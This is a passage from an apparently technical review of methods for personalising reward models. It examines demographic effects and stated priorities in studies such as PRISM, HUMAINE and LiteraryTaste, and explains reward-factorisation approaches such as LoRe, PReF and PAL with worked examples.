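These changes in rank are the study's only effect sizes for preferences. It doesn't report how many people in each group preferred a given reply, or whether knowing someone's group helps predict their next choice. The significance tests compare the groups' empathy scores, not their rankings of the models.

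Chance could account for much of the movement in the rankings. There were 181 British participants but only 26 Americans. If everyone made about the same number of comparisons, the Americans made roughly 160. The study ranks models by how they do against a single reference model, so each of the other eight would have had about 20 American comparisons. A model with a true win rate of 50% could easily win anywhere from 30% to 70% of 20 comparisons. The empathy groups are larger, with perhaps 80 comparisons per model, but their win rates are still uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. People low in cognitive empathy put Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B in their top three, while people low in affective empathy put both near the bottom. Many people probably belong to both groups, so such a large gap looks more like noise than a real difference in preferences.

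Wang and colleagues also suggest that empathy explains the national difference. They describe the British participants as more empathetic, but in their table the Americans score higher on both kinds of empathy.

Llama 3 70B came near the top on several overlapping measures of high empathy. Participants called its replies emotionally intelligent in 82% of evaluations, compared with 58% for Qwen1.5 110B, but by word count it used the least emotional vocabulary of the nine models. If people high in empathy prefer its replies, a preference model can use this only if its features capture what those people respond to. A feature that counted emotional words would push the prediction in the wrong direction.

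A much larger study gives better evidence of group differences. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom talk to two anonymous AI models at once, on a subject of their choice, and then say which was better. The project, called HUMAINE, compared 28 models. Its statistical model is a version of the covariate equation in which the only feature of a response is which AI model wrote it. For a given rater, the advantage of model i over model j is

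η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (1/√3)(Δ_i − Δ_j)

Here θ is an AI model's overall skill, and Δ is the sum of three adjustments to that skill, one each for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. The factor 1/√3 keeps the sum on the same scale as a single adjustment. The equation has no term for the individual rater, so it corresponds to B z_u without e_u.

AI models' rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Each of the 22 groups contributed at least 1,848 comparisons, so these differences are much less likely to be noise than those in the study of dilemmas.

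A large change in rank may still involve a small change in preference. Petrova and colleagues found that many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. If η is 0.02 for younger people and −0.02 for older people, two models swap places, but the share of people preferring the first (leaving out ties) only falls from 51% in the younger group to 49% in the older group. Knowing a person's age would then raise accuracy in predicting their preference from 50% to 51%.

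*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a more direct measure, the probability that two randomly drawn groups prefer opposite models in a pair. But this measure needs many votes. The paper's analysis of HUMAINE covers 15 models, or 105 pairs, and the smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes, about 13 per pair. With so few votes, the majorities in two groups would prefer different models on many pairs by chance.

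Other choices show less sign of group differences. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people read each scenario and picked the preferable of two actions, giving about 23,000 judgments in total. All the recorded demographic groups picked the action expressing a given trait at similar rates, though these averages could hide opposite differences on particular scenarios. Chen and colleagues found that adding demographics lowered accuracy in predicting held-out choices between AI responses in PRISM, as the next section explains.

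### Demographics and the use of the rating scale

In a related test on PRISM, Raj looked instead at how participants used the slider. He tested whether a rater's offset (how high their marks are in general) or slope (how much their marks rise with a shared reward model's score) varied with age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency.

That makes 12 tests, so one or two might look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Only the relationship between gender and the offset remained significant after this correction. Its eta squared was 0.018, so gender accounted for 1.8% of the variance in raters' offsets. Raj's estimate of the spread in offsets implies a standard deviation of about 11 points on the 100-point scale. With equal numbers of men and women, 1.8% of that variance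 would correspond to an average gap of roughly 3 points between them.

Raj concludes that demographic groups can't replace individual calibration. The evidence supports this for how people use the rating scale, but it is much weaker for which responses they choose, which the offset doesn't affect. People of different ages could use the slider in the same way and still prefer different responses.

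The slope is a little more informative. If a group's tastes were very different from the majority's, its members' marks should follow the shared reward model less closely, giving them lower slopes. Raj found no significant difference of this kind. But a slope also depends on how widely a person spreads their marks, and one overall slope could miss a difference limited to a few features or topics.

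### Representation and particular topics

Demographics can strongly affect a pooled model even when they do little to predict any one person's preference. If 55% of one group and 45% of the other prefer the longer response, the pooled model's ranking depends on the mix of raters. When 80% of a developer's raters come from the first group, 53% of all choices favour the longer response, and the model ranks it first. When 80% come from the second group, the figure is 47% and the order reverses. The difference between the two groups adds only five points to accuracy for individuals, yet it decides which response every user gets. If the shares were 70% and 60%, the longer response would rank first whatever the mix.

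Petrova and colleagues therefore adjust for who took part. They add the group adjustments, weighted by each group's share of the census population, to each AI model's overall skill. This corrects the average when the sample is, for example, younger than the population. It doesn't personalise anything, and it can't correct for characteristics the researchers didn't record. Developers also need demographic records to check whether a pooled model serves some group badly, as in the earlier example of the college-admissions assistant that stopped mentioning grants for poorer students.

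The case for using demographics to personalise responses is strongest on topics tied to people's identity. Orlikowski and colleagues note that demographic effects on ratings seem largest when the text concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic content. In the covariate equation, B then depends on the prompt, so an average over all prompts may hide a useful effect. Suppose a characteristic splits raters into two equal groups that have the same preferences on 19 prompts out of 20. On the remaining prompt, 70% of one group and 30% of the other prefer the first response. Knowing a rater's group raises accuracy by 20 points on that prompt, but by only one point overall.

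Existing studies may have included few prompts of this kind. In HUMAINE, 71.5% of conversations were requests for information, and common subjects included health, sport, technology and cooking. When participants compared the two AI models, 65% of their answers on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% of their answers on the overall winner. PRISM's conversations about values and controversial subjects offer a better chance of finding such effects, though each participant had only about two conversations of each type.

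Differences between demographic groups can be small even on a sensitive topic. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) collected fairness judgments about pairs of sentences and found that White annotators' odds of answering "Not Unfair" were 0.94 times those of other annotators. If 50% of the others gave that answer, about 48.5% of White annotators would. Demographics were more clearly related to what annotators thought the average American would say than to their own opinions.

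Even where a characteristic divides people 70% to 30%, a model that relies on it will be wrong about three people in ten, and on a subject such as religion those people may resent the guess. In the earlier example of someone struggling with a loss, a developer could record the person's religion and infer whether they would like a reply that draws on faith, or could just ask them.

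## Do people's stated priorities predict their choices?

Many AI assistants already ask users what they want, for example through a settings page where people can write that they prefer accurate, safe, concise or creative answers. Economists call these stated preferences, and call the preferences implied by people's choices revealed preferences. The two differ in many areas. For instance, people who say they worry about privacy often do little to protect it.

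In the PRISM data, Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between how important participants said an attribute was in the opening survey and what they reported about it after each conversation. They suggested that the particular conversation, the AI models or the task design might explain this. A working paper by Chen and colleagues tests whether people who say they value an attribute also give higher ratings to responses that have more of it.

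### Seven priorities and twelve features

In the survey, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed that it was important for an AI language model to do certain things, such as produce "factual and informative responses". Chen and colleagues use the seven attributes that participants also rated after each conversation. For each one, they chose a feature that a computer can measure in the text of a response.

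| Attribute | Mean importance | Text measure | Association with perceived performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | Similarity to the prompt | 0.01 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | Density of names and numbers | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | Absence of cut-off or repetitive text | 0.09 |
| Safety | 80.5 | Words of caution | −0.01 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | Phrases such as "some people argue" | 0.08 |
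| Creativity | 69.8 | Variety of vocabulary | 0.01 |
| Reflecting my values | 54.2 | Similarity to the participant's self-description | 0.02 |

They also measured five features that were not in the survey: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusal or disclaimer language.

Nearly everyone said that helpfulness and factuality were important, so the raw ratings barely distinguish one person from another. Chen and colleagues therefore mostly use relative priorities. They subtract a person's average importance rating from each of their ratings, then divide by the spread of those ratings. Someone who gives helpfulness 95 and everything else 90 then has a clear priority, even though all the ratings are high. This method excludes 33 participants who rated all seven attributes the same.

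After each conversation, participants rated how well their chosen response had performed on each attribute. The last column of the table shows how closely the text measures matched these ratings, as standardised figures where zero means no association. Only the measures of fluency and diversity had much association with the perceptions they were meant to capture. Length was more closely associated with perceived factuality (0.09) than the density of names and numbers.

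Length also had the strongest relationship with the ratings themselves. Among responses to the same prompt, a response one standard deviation (SD) longer than another was rated 5.56 points higher out of 100, after adjusting for AI model and position on the screen. Ratings were 3.69 points higher for each SD of similarity to the prompt and 2.14 points lower for each SD of refusal language. Together, the five features missing from the survey explained slightly more of the variation in ratings than the seven text measures designed to match the survey.

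### Testing whether priorities change the weights

A questionnaire answer can help predict choices only if people who answer differently also give different weights to features of a response. Statisticians call this moderation. A positive moderation figure means that people who say they value an attribute give more weight to the matching feature.

Helpfulness gave the clearest result, and the only one of the seven to survive correction for multiple testing, though it did so only for the raw ratings. Participants whose raw importance rating for helpfulness was one SD above average gave similarity to the prompt a weight of about 4.2, which was 0.50 points more than participants with an average rating. Those one SD below average gave it about 3.2. Both groups favoured responses that were similar to the prompt, so this difference would change the order of two responses only when they scored almost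 equally.

Across all seven attributes, the average moderation was 0.09 rating points (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25). When Chen and colleagues randomly reassigned the questionnaires among participants 1,000 times, people's own questionnaires did not give a reliably higher average than other people's (p = 0.17).

### Three measurements of the same attributes

This failure might only mean the text measures were poor, because someone who cares about factual answers has no reason to prefer a response for having more capital letters and digits. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two measures based on what participants perceived.

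The first is a composite of all 12 features. They estimated how strongly each feature was associated with perceived performance on an attribute in half of the participants, then used those estimates as weights to score the responses that the other half had rated. A long response with few refusals might score well on factuality this way, even with a low density of names and numbers.

The second is a profile of the AI model that wrote the response, made by averaging how well other participants thought that model had performed on each attribute. It does not use the text of the response. People who value safety may perceive more of it in everything they read, so Chen and colleagues first removed the part of each person's perceptions that that person's priorities predicted.

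They put all three measurements into a joint model, which estimates what each contributes when the other two are also present.

| Measurement | Average moderation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Text measure | 0.00 | −0.17 to 0.15 |
| Composite of features | 0.33 | −0.10 to 0.56 |
| Profile of the AI model | 0.85 | 0.15 to 1.13 |

People who gave an attribute high priority tended to prefer models that others perceived as strong on it. The intervals come from resampling participants and rebuilding the measurements each time, so they include measurement uncertainty. The advantage of profiles over text measures held up in this resampling, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.12. The composites fell between the two and were not clearly distinguishable from either.

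The profiles might just measure general quality. When participants found an AI model helpful, they usually also found it factual and fluent, and the profiles for different attributes had an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. Chen and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they removed the quality that all seven profiles shared, and the average moderation was still 0.29 (standard error 0.08). Second, they paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, such as the importance of safety with perceived creativity. The six sets of wrong pairings averaged −0.06 and the largest was 0.28, compared with 0.93 for the right pairings in the same kind of model. The relationship is therefore at least partly specific to the attribute people named.

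However, the effect is too small to reorder many responses. If the profiles are measured in SDs, like the text features, and general quality is removed, an attribute being one SD more important to a person changes their rating by about 0.3 points for each SD by which the AI model stands out on it. Seven such adjustments, some up and some down, would typically add up to less than one point (0.29 × √7 ≈ 0.8). The gap between the highest and lowest ratings in a conversation is typically 52 points.

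### Requests for shorter or longer answers

The survey had no question about length, but some participants raised it. After each conversation, participants wrote a few lines about what had been good or bad and what they would change. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers in these comments. With these rules, they found at least one request for a shorter answer from 7% of participants, and at least one for a longer or more detailed answer from 24%.

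Each participant's score was the share of their conversations with a request for a shorter answer, minus the share with a request for a longer one. The score came from the person's other conversations, so that their ratings were not explained by comments about those same ratings. The weight on length was 6.16 rating points lower at a score of one than at a score of zero. Someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations, and never for longer ones, would therefore have a weight about 3 points lower than someone who made no requests, a difference of more than half the average weight of 5.56.

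The relationship also held for comments from earlier conversations alone, with a coefficient of −3.50, so the requests came before the ratings they helped to predict. Requests for longer answers were much more common, so most of the evidence probably comes from people who wanted more detail.

Comments from the same conversation showed no such relationship (−0.39, p = 0.54). People wrote these comments after continuing with the response they had rated highest, so those who complained that it was too long had often just chosen a long response, which may explain the result.

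Relative priorities did not predict the weight on length, either alone (p = 0.22) or alongside the requests (p = 0.17). The raw importance ratings did (p = 0.006), mainly because people who wanted an AI to reflect their values rewarded length less. Chen and colleagues had not expected this. The wording of that question doesn't suggest a preference for short answers, so its ratings are much harder to interpret than a request for brevity.

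An independent coder checked samples of the comments. About three quarters of the requests the rules found were real, but the rules missed roughly four in five of the requests people made, especially indirect ones such as asking for more examples. These errors could have made the estimated relationship weaker or stronger than the true one. Chen and colleagues planned the test of the text measures before fitting any model of the ratings, but added the comparison of the three measurements and the analysis of requests afterwards. Those two results need to be repeated on new data.

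### Predicting held-out choices

Chen and colleagues then tested whether any of this information helps to predict individual choices, using data from about 1,300 participants with at least four conversations each. They started with a linear pooled model that used the features of each response, the AI model that wrote it and its position on the screen. This model ranked 65.8% of held-out pairs in the same order as the participant had. They then added one kind of personal information at a time.

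| Change to the linear pooled model | Change in pairwise accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add priorities that alter feature weights | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add priorities matched to model profiles | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Add reasons given in other conversations | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Add requests and similar comments from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
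| Add personal feature weights from other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Use a stronger pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Extra information can lower accuracy because the model has to learn how to use it. The model needs a separate coefficient for each combination of demographic category and feature, and when the true effects are small, errors in estimating them can lower accuracy more than including them raises it. In the version of the comparison that Chen and colleagues planned in advance, adding demographics lowered accuracy by 0.32 points, though the interval just included zero.

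Using people's requests gave a gain of 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra correct pair in 770. The evidence for this gain is not very strong, because the intervals aren't corrected for the 12 comparisons in the contest. If none of the 12 had a real effect and their errors were independent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one interval would lie entirely above zero. Using a person's taste for particular AI models, learned from their other conversations, gave the same gain, but the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.30.

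Accuracy was 0.36 points higher (0.12 to 0.60) with the requests than with the priorities that altered feature weights, but much of that difference arose because those priorities lowered accuracy. The requests' advantage over the priorities matched to model profiles was only 0.11 points, with an interval that included zero. Adding the importance ratings to the requests lowered accuracy by 0.33 points, which more than cancelled the gain.

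The stronger pooled model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Unlike a linear model, it can learn that extra length helps only up to a point, or that one feature matters more when another is present. About a third of its gain came from training on pairs of responses instead of individual ratings, and the rest came from this flexibility. Adding stated priorities lowered its accuracy by 0.07 points, so they were no more useful to a model that could combine them with features in complicated ways.

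Personal feature weights lowered the average squared error in predicted ratings by 2.1 squared rating points, and priorities matched to model profiles lowered it by 1.3, but neither detectably improved the predicted order of the responses. A model can learn how a person uses the rating scale without getting better at predicting which response they prefer.

### Readers and short pieces of fiction

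PRISM participants made few choices, and each saw different responses. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected more choices from each person. They asked 60 readers about their reading habits, why they read, which genres they enjoyed, and how important they found 12 qualities such as rich characters and original style. Each reader then chose between the two passages in each of 100 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long and mostly by human writers, and three readers judged each pair.

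The readers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.14. With two options of about equal popularity, this means two readers picked the same passage about 57% of the time.

The researchers tried to predict each reader's choices from their earlier choices, from their survey answers and demographics, or from all three. The table shows some of the main results.

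| Information and method | New pairs, seen readers | Unseen readers |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of the reader's own choices, fine-tuned language model | 75.7% | – |
| 90 of the reader's own choices, logistic regression | 62.4% | – |
| Survey answers adjusting shared weights | 62.4% | 63.4% |
| Survey answers in a prompt to OpenAI's o4-mini | 61.4% | – |
| Survey answers placed before each passage, fine-tuned language model | 54.4% | 52.2% |

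Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use and that personal choices worked much better. But the fine-tuned model's 75.7% accuracy is probably too high. They tested the model after each of ten passes through the training data and reported the pass with the best test accuracy. Each test set had at most ten pairs. If they chose the best pass separately for each test set, even a model that guessed at random on every pass would average about 74%. A real model gives similar answers from one pass to the next, so the inflation would be smaller, but its size is unknown. Logistic regression, whose results they did not select this way, did no better with 90 personal choices than the best survey method.

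It is just as hard to tell whether the survey answers helped. The best survey method starts from weights shared by all readers and adjusts them slightly using each person's answers. This method has the right form for the moderation test, but Chung and colleagues don't report how the shared weights would have performed without the adjustment. We can roughly estimate how well a model could do without information about the reader. With 57% agreement between pairs of readers, each reader sides with the majority of their group of three about 79% of the time. o4-mini, given no information about the readers, predicted the majority choice about as well as the best trained model, which was right 67.7% of the time. A model with that accuracy would match an individual reader's choice about 60% of the time. The survey methods reached 61% to 63%, so the answers may have contributed very little.

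The worst results may reflect the methods more than the survey. The fine-tuned model that was given the survey answers before each passage was right only 55% of the time even on its training data, so it had hardly learned anything. In another method, the researchers gave a logistic regression the answers alongside the difference between the two passages. The answers could then change only the predicted chance that a reader would pick whichever passage came first, not the weights on the differences between passages.

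### Why stated priorities predict so little

People may not know what drives their choices. Psychologists have long found that the weights people report giving to different pieces of information only partly match the weights their judgments imply. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their choices with plausible theories about what should have mattered. The results on length suggest that people have some self-knowledge, since their requests matched the weights in their other conversations. The reasons participants gave are weaker evidence of self-knowledge. These reasons were closely associated with how well participants thought the response had performed on the same attribute (a standardised association of 0.55), but barely associated with the response's measured features (0.05 or less). However, participants answered both questions about an attribute at the same point,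 so they may have kept their answers consistent.

People may also know what they want but struggle to put it into words. The experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared instructions people wrote for an AI with choices they made. As few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as the written instructions did. Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap between the two methods to the difficulty of turning preferences into prompts. When asked which method to use, participants often picked the less accurate one, so developers can't rely on users to know which will work better.

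The comparison may also use the wrong measure of what people mean. This explanation has the most support in PRISM, where the same priorities had no average relationship with the text measures but a clear one with the profiles. The choice of measure also matters in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which compares the importance people said they gave to features of moral decisions with the importance inferred from their choices. The order of the features matched more consistently across groups of participants than the scores did. Still, mismatched measures can't be the whole explanation in PRISM. A profile averages many people's opinions, which makes it more reliable than a measurement of one response. The composites were also meant to capture perceptions, but they predicted new participants' perceptions poorly, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.12. Even when Chen and colleagues matched priorities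 to profiles, accuracy rose by only 0.02 points.

Context accounts for some of the gap. A person who says that factual answers are important may care about this when asking about medicine and much less when asking for a joke, but one importance rating has to cover both. As described earlier, most feature weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people.

Too little data is a more plausible explanation for some methods' poor results than for others'. A median of six conversations per person is far too few to estimate individual feature weights. But the link between priorities and weights can be learned from all participants, and with about 1,300 people the intervals are narrow. For each of the four ways Chen and colleagues used stated priorities, the upper end of the interval was at most 0.17 points. More participants answering the same seven questions would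 therefore probably not help much, though better questions might. The shortage of people is a more serious problem in LiteraryTaste, where the models had to learn from 54 readers how to use 93 numbers about each one.

Both datasets are narrow. PRISM participants stated their priorities once and rated short answers from late-2023 models in brief sessions. Someone who wants more detail in answers that short may want something quite different from someone who asks the same of a current assistant that writes several pages. LiteraryTaste's passages are too short to show a plot developing.

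The results on length suggest asking people directly about visible features of a response, such as its length or whether it uses lists. PRISM can't show how well this would work, because participants made their requests only after seeing responses. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment: asking people for both abstract priorities and concrete preferences before they rate anything, then varying the matching qualities of the responses independently. With more ratings from each person, the experiment could also test whether either kind of answer improves predictions of their later choices.

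## How can a few shared scoring functions describe many raters?

Chen, Zheng and Zhu picked their 12 features in advance, and PRISM participants clearly differed on only five of them. An alternative is to use everyone's choices to find a small number of scoring functions on which people do differ, and then estimate only how much each rater cares about each function. Researchers call this reward factorisation:

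r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = Σ_k w_uk φ_k(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. The functions φ_k are shared, so each gives a response the same score for every rater. Only the weights w_u differ between raters.

The idea comes from recommender systems, and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traces it to collaborative ranking. This approach represents preferences as a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. Each cell records how much that person would like that item, and almost all the cells are unknown. If every row is a mixture of the same few underlying rows, the table has low rank, and one person's choices help to fill in other people's rows.

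To see how this relates to the parts of a rating, let w̄ be the average weights in the population and d_u the rater's departure from them:

r_u(x, y) = w̄ · φ(x, y) + d_u · φ(x, y)

The first term is the response main effect, which is the same for every rater, and the second is the rater-by-response interaction. A pooled reward model has only the first term. Factorisation adds the second but restricts it, because with three functions raters can differ from the consensus in at most three independent ways.

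### A worked example

Suppose the first function rewards detail and the second rewards a conversational tone. Response 1 scores 1.5 higher than response 2 on detail and 1.0 lower on tone, so the difference in their scores is (1.5, −1.0).

| Rater's weights (detail, tone) | Difference in reward | Chance of preferring response 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.56 |
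| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | 0.38 |

The first and last raters agree about which of the two responses is more detailed and which is more conversational, but they prefer different ones. A pooled model with equal weights predicts that both prefer response 1. Because the weights in this example add up to one, the weight on detail is enough to describe each rater, and a rater prefers response 2 when that weight is below 0.4.

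Once the functions are known, fitting a new rater is ordinary logistic regression. The inputs are the differences between the responses' scores on each function, and the coefficients are the rater's weights.

### Learning the functions

The functions and the weights are both unknown at the start of training, so the model learns them together. For each choice in the data, it scores the two responses with every function, combines the score differences using the current weights of the rater who made the choice, and predicts the probability of that choice. Training then adjusts that rater's weights and the shared functions to reduce the prediction error. The only addition to ordinary preference data is a pseudonymous rater ID, and raters don't have to explain, or even know, what drives their choices.

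Barreto and colleagues call their version a reward-feature model. They took a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma language model, replaced its final layer with one output per function, and trained the whole network. For a new rater, they freeze the network and fit only that rater's weights on the functions.

A test of this approach used simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features, such as length and the proportion of adverbs. The model learned its own functions without seeing the 13 features. With 32 learned functions, its accuracy for new simulated raters was 55% after one choice, 59% after five, 71% after ten, 77% after 30 and 79% after 90. The simulated raters were perfectly consistent, so real people would probably need more choices.

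Barreto and colleagues also tried a shortcut, using ten choices to fit each new rater's weights on the 1,024 features in the last layer of a pooled model. This did no better than the pooled model without personalisation. They suggest that a model trained without rater IDs doesn't learn the features people disagree about. But the shortcut could just as well have failed because it had to fit 1,024 weights from ten choices, compared with 32 for the reward-feature model.

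LoRe relies on a pooled model's features but avoids the second problem. Bose and colleagues keep an existing reward model frozen and take from it the 4,096 numbers it uses to represent a prompt and response, known as an embedding, e(x, y). Each shared function is a weighted sum of those numbers:

φ(x, y) = A e(x, y)

LoRe learns A from all the training raters together, and a new rater needs only a few weights on the resulting functions. With five functions and 1,000 raters, A contains 20,480 numbers and the raters' weights add 5,000. Separate linear models for all 1,000 raters would need about 4.1 million in total. Training takes little compute, but LoRe can't recover a distinction that the frozen model has discarded. Bose and colleagues describe more flexible versions that replace A with a small neural network or fine-tune the earlier layers.

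Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that training the scoring functions and weights together can be unstable. The two are multiplied together, which gives the loss many local minima, and different random starting points led to models of different quality. Their method, PReF, instead starts from a table of the training choices, with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the few patterns that best reconstruct the table, and these give the initial weights and functions. PReF then trains both on the choices as usual, with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Results varied more across ten training runs when either the initial guess or the penalty was left out.

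The table is useful only if many raters judge the same pairs. In PRISM they hardly ever do, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate the participants, which gave them 50 judgments per prompt. PReF's results on PRISM therefore describe these simulated raters, not the original participants.

### Restricting the weights

Reward-feature models and PReF allow any weights, including negative ones. LoRe requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so the rater's reward is a weighted average of the shared scores. This prevents a few odd choices by a new rater from producing extreme weights.

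The restriction also limits which tastes LoRe can represent. If all the functions score response 1 higher, the model must predict that every rater prefers it. Weights can't be negative, so the model needs a function that rewards brevity to represent a person who dislikes length. The total weight is also fixed, so LoRe can't distinguish between raters who have the same priorities but follow them more or less consistently. In the worked example, doubling the weights from (0.8, 0.2) to (1.6, 0.4) would raise the chance of preferring response 1 from 73% to 88% without changing the order of any responses, but LoRe has to use (0.8, 0.2) for both raters.

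*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is based on a different model of taste, the ideal point model, in which each person has an ideal response in mind and prefers whichever option is closer to it. This suits qualities such as length, where people usually want a certain amount rather than as much as possible.

In the version called PAL-A, a shared network f places responses in a space where distance reflects how similar they seem to people. The model also learns a few prototype ideal points, p_k, that all raters share. A rater's own ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, again with non-negative weights that add up to one:

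a_u = Σ_k w_uk p_k

score_u(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖²

Suppose length is all that matters and there are two prototypes, at 100 and 500 words. A rater with weights of (0.25, 0.75) has an ideal length of 400 words and prefers a 300-word response to a 150-word or 600-word one. A single weight on length couldn't produce that pattern, because it would always score either the longest or the shortest response highest.

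The two pictures are closer than they look. If L is the length of a response and a is the rater's ideal length, the score is

−(L − a)² = −L² + 2aL − a²

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels. This leaves −L², which all raters share, plus L multiplied by a personal weight of 2a. A factorisation with two functions, L and L², can therefore represent people with different ideal lengths. The same algebra works for PAL-A whenever f is linear, but if f is a neural network, the score depends on the rater's weights in a more complicated way.

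In a second version, PAL-B, the prototypes depend on the prompt, and the score measures how well the response matches the rater's mixture of those prototypes. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of reward factorisation, in which each shared function measures how well a response matches one prototype.

| Method | What raters share | What is personal | Limits on the weights |
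|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features | A fine-tuned language model with several outputs | Weights on the outputs | None |
| LoRe | A linear map on a frozen reward model's embeddings | Weights on the resulting functions | Non-negative, sum to one |
| PReF | A network with several outputs, started from a table of choices | Weights on the outputs | Penalty on large weights |
| PAL-A | A space of responses and a few prototype ideal points | The mixture of prototypes | Non-negative, sum to one |
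| PAL-B | A space of responses and prototypes that depend on the prompt | The mixture of prototypes | Non-negative, sum to one |

### More raters or more choices from each?

A developer who can pay for 10,000 comparisons might collect 100 from each of 100 raters or ten from each of 1,000. Barreto and colleagues prove a result that bears on this decision. Let N be the number of raters and n the number of comparisons from each, and scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a given model's average loss on the collected data and its average loss in the whole population is at most

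(1 / 3N) [ g + √( g² + 18 g N (V_within / n + V_between) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within measures how much the loss varies between comparisons by the same rater, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. Only V_within is divided by n, so more comparisons from the same people can't reduce the gap below a certain floor, because those people may be unrepresentative. Recruiting more raters shrinks the bound toward zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

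The size of the effect depends on the two variances. The table uses made-up values of 0.04 for V_within and 0.01 for V_between, with δ = 0.05.

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Total | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |

For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a newly drawn rater. But the bound applies to a model that already exists, and a factorised model has to learn each rater's weights from that rater's choices. With one choice per person, the data couldn't show that people who like detail in one answer also like it in another. So it makes sense to recruit widely while still collecting several comparisons from each person.

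A second theorem by Barreto and colleagues shows that a personalised model may need more data, because a model that can treat raters differently has more ways to fit the data. If everyone has the same tastes, the developer gains nothing from personalisation to make up for this.

A theorem in *PAL* separates the data needed for the shared part from the data needed for the personal part. It concerns a new rater and compares the learned model with the best possible one, which would have ideal prototypes and know the rater's weights exactly. With K prototypes and embeddings of D numbers, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra loss is at most about

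√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K / n)

N is the number of training raters and n is now the number of comparisons from the new rater. The first term is the error in the shared part, which falls as more people contribute training data. Only more choices from the new rater can reduce the second term. With eight prototypes instead of two, the new rater would have to make four times as many choices to keep that term the same. The proof assumes a linear map and randomly drawn pairs, so the formula shows roughly how the errors scale but can't give the number of comparisons a real product would need.

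### Choosing which comparisons to show

Some comparisons reveal much more about a rater than others. If two responses score the same on every shared function, the choice between them reveals nothing about the rater's weights. The same is true if there are two functions, the weights must add up to one, and one response scores 1 higher on both functions, because the difference in reward is then 1 for every rater.

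PReF looks for pairs whose outcome is hard to predict because the rater's weights are still uncertain. After each choice, it re-estimates the weights, ŵ, and updates a matrix that records what the earlier comparisons have revealed:

H = Σ_s σ′(ŵ · Δφ_s) Δφ_s Δφ_sᵀ + βI

Δφ_s is the difference between the two responses in comparison s. The slope σ′ is largest, at 0.25, when the model gives the two responses equal chances of being preferred, so such pairs add the most information. The last term comes from the penalty on large weights. The uncertainty about a new pair grows with Δφᵀ H⁻¹ Δφ.

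Suppose a rater has made four comparisons, each with a difference of (2, 0), and has chosen the more detailed response twice and the less detailed one twice. The estimated weights are both zero. Each comparison adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the entry for detail, so with β = 1 that entry is 5, while the entry for tone is still 1. A new pair that differs by one unit of detail has a value of 1/5 = 0.2, and one that differs by one unit of tone has a value of 1. PReF would therefore choose the pair that differs in tone. Under this method, the rater's split choices count as evidence that detail matters little to them, while no comparison has yet tested tone.

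PReF can calculate which difference between two responses would be the most informative and have a language model write a pair that differs in that way, rather than searching through existing pairs. With simulated raters, 15 comparisons selected for uncertainty worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. However, the uncertainty PReF measures is limited to the scoring functions it already has. If a rater cares about something that none of them measures, PReF will never select a comparison to test for it.

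### Functions with names

The functions in these methods are outputs of a neural network, and a developer can't tell from a weight of 0.7 on the third output what the rater likes. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead starts by finding features that a person can understand, then tests which ones raters disagree about, and fits personal weights last.

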